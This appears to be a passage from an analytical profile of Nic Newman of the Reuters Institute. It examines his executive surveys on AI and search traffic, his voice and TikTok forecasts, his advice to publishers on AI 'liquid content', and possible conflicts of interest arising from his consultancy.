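When Newman handed the Digital News Report to Egan, he kept his other annual publication, the Trends and Predictions report, which the Institute has published each January since at least 2016. For this report, Newman asks people who run news organisations, rather than the public, what they are planning and what worries them, and adds his own forecasts for the year.

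The Institute chooses whom to survey, inviting people who hold senior editorial, commercial or product jobs and have some say in their company's digital strategy. *Trends and Predictions 2025* (Newman and Cherubini, 2025) used answers from 326 of them in 51 countries. The 2026 edition had 280 respondents, also from 51 countries, an average of between five and six per country.

The Institute calls this a strategic sample and does not present it as representative. The invitations probably favour larger companies whose managers go to conferences and already know the Institute's work. Different people also answer each year, so a change of a few points may reflect only who replied.

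### Search traffic and newsroom work in 2026

In the 2026 edition, 38% of the executives surveyed were confident about the prospects for journalism, down 22 points from four years earlier, but 53% were confident about their own company. The invitation list may explain part of the gap, if struggling publishers are less likely to be on it.

In the 2025 edition, 74% of the executives surveyed were worried about losing readers from search engines. Google had begun to put AI-written answers above its links, and readers who already have the answer may not click. A year later, Newman asked how large the loss would be. On average, the executives expected search traffic to fall by more than 40% over three years.

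The report compared this with figures from Chartbeat, which measures traffic to news sites, showing that visits from Google search had already fallen by about a third in the year to November 2025. A 40% fall over three years is about 16% a year, so the executives expected the decline to slow. They may have thought the new summaries did most of their damage at once, or they may have been too hopeful.

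Respondents were more cautious about AI's effect on newsroom work in 2026 than they had been in 2025. In 2025, 87% said that generative AI was fully or somewhat transforming their newsrooms. In 2026, 44% called the results of their AI projects promising and 42% called them limited, while 67% said AI had not yet led to any job cuts. These answers are compatible, because a tool that transcribes interviews or suggests headlines can change everyone's daily work without making anyone redundant, but they do suggest that "transforming" was an overstatement.

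Newman also asked what newsrooms should do more or less of to compete with AI, and 264 people answered. Each score below is the percentage who said "more" minus the percentage who said "less".

| Type of journalism | Score |
|---|---|
| Original investigations and reporting on the ground | +91 |
| Analysis and explanation | +82 |
| Human stories | +72 |
| Evergreen articles, which stay useful for months or years | −32 |
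| General news | −38 |
| Service journalism, such as practical advice | −42 |

The positive scores are weak evidence of what publishers will do. Few editors would say in a survey that investigations matter less, and investigations are expensive. The negative scores are more informative because, in giving them, the executives conceded that some of what they now publish has poor prospects.

In *Publishers focus on distinctiveness and trust*, his article on the findings, Newman wrote that the industry was "still at the early stages" of the shift to generative AI. He described both AI answer engines and human creators as threats. A publisher that responds to answer engines by becoming more personal and distinctive therefore competes with creators, who already offer that.

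### The voice forecast

In 2018, when smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo were spreading quickly, Newman interviewed publishers, including the BBC and the Financial Times, for *The Future of Voice and the Implications for News*. Most of the publishers expected voice technology to affect their business significantly within a decade.

The study gave some reason for doubt. Kinsella's *Nic Newman on Voice Assistants and the Media* (2018), a podcast interview about the study, linked to the results under a headline calling music the "killer app" for smart speakers. Newman also joined a panel on smart speakers at the news:rewired conference, where one question was whether journalism could make any money on them. Tinworth (2019), in *News on Smart Speakers*, dates the event to March 2018, but his write-up appeared in March 2019, so the year is probably a mistake.

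According to infoDOCKET's *Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism Releases “Digital News Report 2020”* (2020), use of smart speakers for any purpose rose in a year from 14% to 19% in Britain and from 7% to 12% in Germany, but use for news remained low in every market. Publishers soon lost interest, and in the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2022* (2022), only 14% said they would put more resources into voice, compared with 80% for podcasts and other digital audio.

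Radio has done better on smart speakers. Ofcom's *Audio Report 2025* (2025) found that listening through the devices was still rising slowly in Britain, and RedTech (2025) put it at 18% of all radio listening. Some of that must be news, because 52% of speech radio listeners told Ofcom they tuned in to catch up on the news. People who ask a speaker for a radio station may not count hearing a bulletin as using the speaker for news, so the low survey figures may miss some listening. But broadcasters already had most of these listeners.

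So far, the forecast looks wrong for newspapers and partly right for broadcasters, but it runs until 2028. Newman has since suggested that AI will turn publishers' newsletters into "really convenient" audio digests. If those catch on, the publishers of 2018 could still be right about voice, though AI companies might get the gains.

### TikTok and news creators

The University of Oxford lists two later studies among Newman's selected publications. For *How publishers are learning to create and distribute news on TikTok* (2022), he checked whether the leading publishers in 44 countries had active TikTok accounts and interviewed some that did. About half (49%) of the publishers were posting regularly. Checking accounts was a better method than asking executives about their plans, because anyone can see whether an account is active. But it provides little evidence of whether the videos informed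 anyone or earned any money.

For *Mapping News Creators and Influencers in Social and Video Networks* (2025), Newman and his colleagues compared 24 countries using answers from that year's Digital News Report survey, in which people named the individuals they paid attention to for news. Creators mattered much more in the United States than in northern Europe or Japan.

An open question like this favours famous people because respondents have to remember a name. A local creator with a few thousand loyal followers would hardly appear in a national sample of 2,000, so the study is more reliable for identifying the biggest names than for measuring how much news people get from creators in total. The difference between countries should still hold, since the same bias applies everywhere.

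### "General news for anybody"

In 2026 Newman turned these findings into advice for publishers. In *Claude’s ability to remix ‘liquid content’ is ‘serious challenge for news media’*, Tobitt reported on Newman's talk at the Media Voices Publisher Summit in London, apparently that summer. One slide read "AI can do what journalists do quicker and better". Newman had asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the heatwaves in Britain. It answered in question-and-answer form, with graphs he could filter by region and the weather service's warnings.

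Newman used the term "liquid content" for information that AI can convert into whatever format a reader prefers. He expected the threat to grow as AI agents began to bring people news without being asked. ChatGPT Pulse already prepared a morning digest from a user's past chats and calendar.

If a chatbot can adequately summarize the day's events for each reader, a publisher gains little by producing another summary for everybody. Newman therefore wanted publishers to produce less "general news for anybody" and more original reporting. He also recommended audio and video, since text is "very easy for AI to package". He thought publishers should use AI on their own sites too, for example by letting readers ask follow-up questions about a story.

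Newman's second piece of advice was about personalities. He said that publishers' own websites and apps were "broadly a declining business" for generational reasons. According to the 2026 Digital News Report, 52% of people aged 18 to 24 got their news mainly from social media, video networks or AI, up from 40% five years earlier. He thought publishers should still use newsletters and podcasts to draw people back to their websites, but that this would not be enough. He saw more growth in shows built around a presenter or a niche, and cited Goalhanger, a podcast company that had added newsletters and events to its programmes.

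Newman discussed the same argument with two managers from the publisher DPG Media in *Stop making news for everybody*, an episode of the Media Innovatie Podcast. The title is blunter than what he said in London, where he asked only for "less" general news.

The milder version is easier to defend. Chatbot summaries of council meetings and court cases depend on someone having reported the facts first. A single publisher may be wise to leave that work to others, but if most did so, both readers and chatbots would have less reporting to draw on. The advice also suits some organisations better than others. The BBC collects its licence fee from households of every kind, so it can hardly choose a niche and would have to add distinctive work to its general service.

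There is also little evidence that distinctive journalism will pay. The executives who favour it are describing their own product, and the share of people paying for online news had stopped growing by Newman's last edition of the audience survey. He has some evidence that people like personality-led news. He said that audiences as a whole consider it less trustworthy and less impartial than traditional media, but that those who use it rate it higher on every measure, including trust. That may be because people who distrust creators do not watch them.

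The advice also carries a danger that Newman identified in 2009, when he warned publishers not to depend on social networks. He now wants them to put more effort into other companies' platforms, "with all the risks that contains". He may not have changed his mind about those risks, but he seems to think that staying away has become riskier because younger people are leaving publishers' own sites.

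### Advising the companies he studies

Newman gives this kind of advice as a paid consultant as well as in conference talks. Kinsella's biography of him lists the BBC, ITV, the Financial Times and Manchester City football club as clients of his consultancy, Nic Newman Associates. It also describes him as a former senior research fellow in journalism at City University London, though it is unclear how much teaching that involved.

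The best documented project is his 2011 report for the BBC on product management, and product strategy has remained part of his business. There is little public information about his work for the other clients, including any on data or staff training.

The Institute discloses Newman's consultancy in general terms. Newman, Fletcher and Schulz (2020) state in *The Reuters Institute digital survey for 2020* that Newman advises news companies on "product, audience, and business strategies for digital transition". The Institute's podcast about the Trends and Predictions report, *What should we expect from journalism in 2026?*, uses the same wording. Neither statement names a client.

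The two roles help each other. Senior executives are more likely to answer questions from someone they know, so a researcher with no ties to the industry would find it harder to get 280 of them to describe their plans each winter. Someone who has run a product team can also tell which plans are serious and which are merely fashionable.

But the publishers Newman interviewed about voice included two of the clients on Kinsella's list, the BBC and the Financial Times. Kinsella gives no dates for the consultancy work, so it is unclear whether either company was paying Newman at the time. In his London talk, Newman also spoke well of projects at The Guardian, Der Spiegel and Wired, and nothing indicates whether any of them had hired him.

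A consultant on digital change also benefits when publishers believe that change is urgent. This concern is reduced because Newman's warnings mostly agree with the Digital News Report, for which YouGov collects the answers and several academics share the analysis. The Trends and Predictions report is more open to bias, because its results depend on which executives the Institute invites, and Newman interprets them himself or with one co-author.

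Nobody appears to have criticised the arrangement in public. Maria Ressa's complaint did not concern Newman's clients. The Institute could deal with most of the problem by marking each company named in a report that had recently paid one of the report's authors. Some clients might object to losing their privacy, but the Institute could leave any company that wanted to keep the work secret out of the examples.
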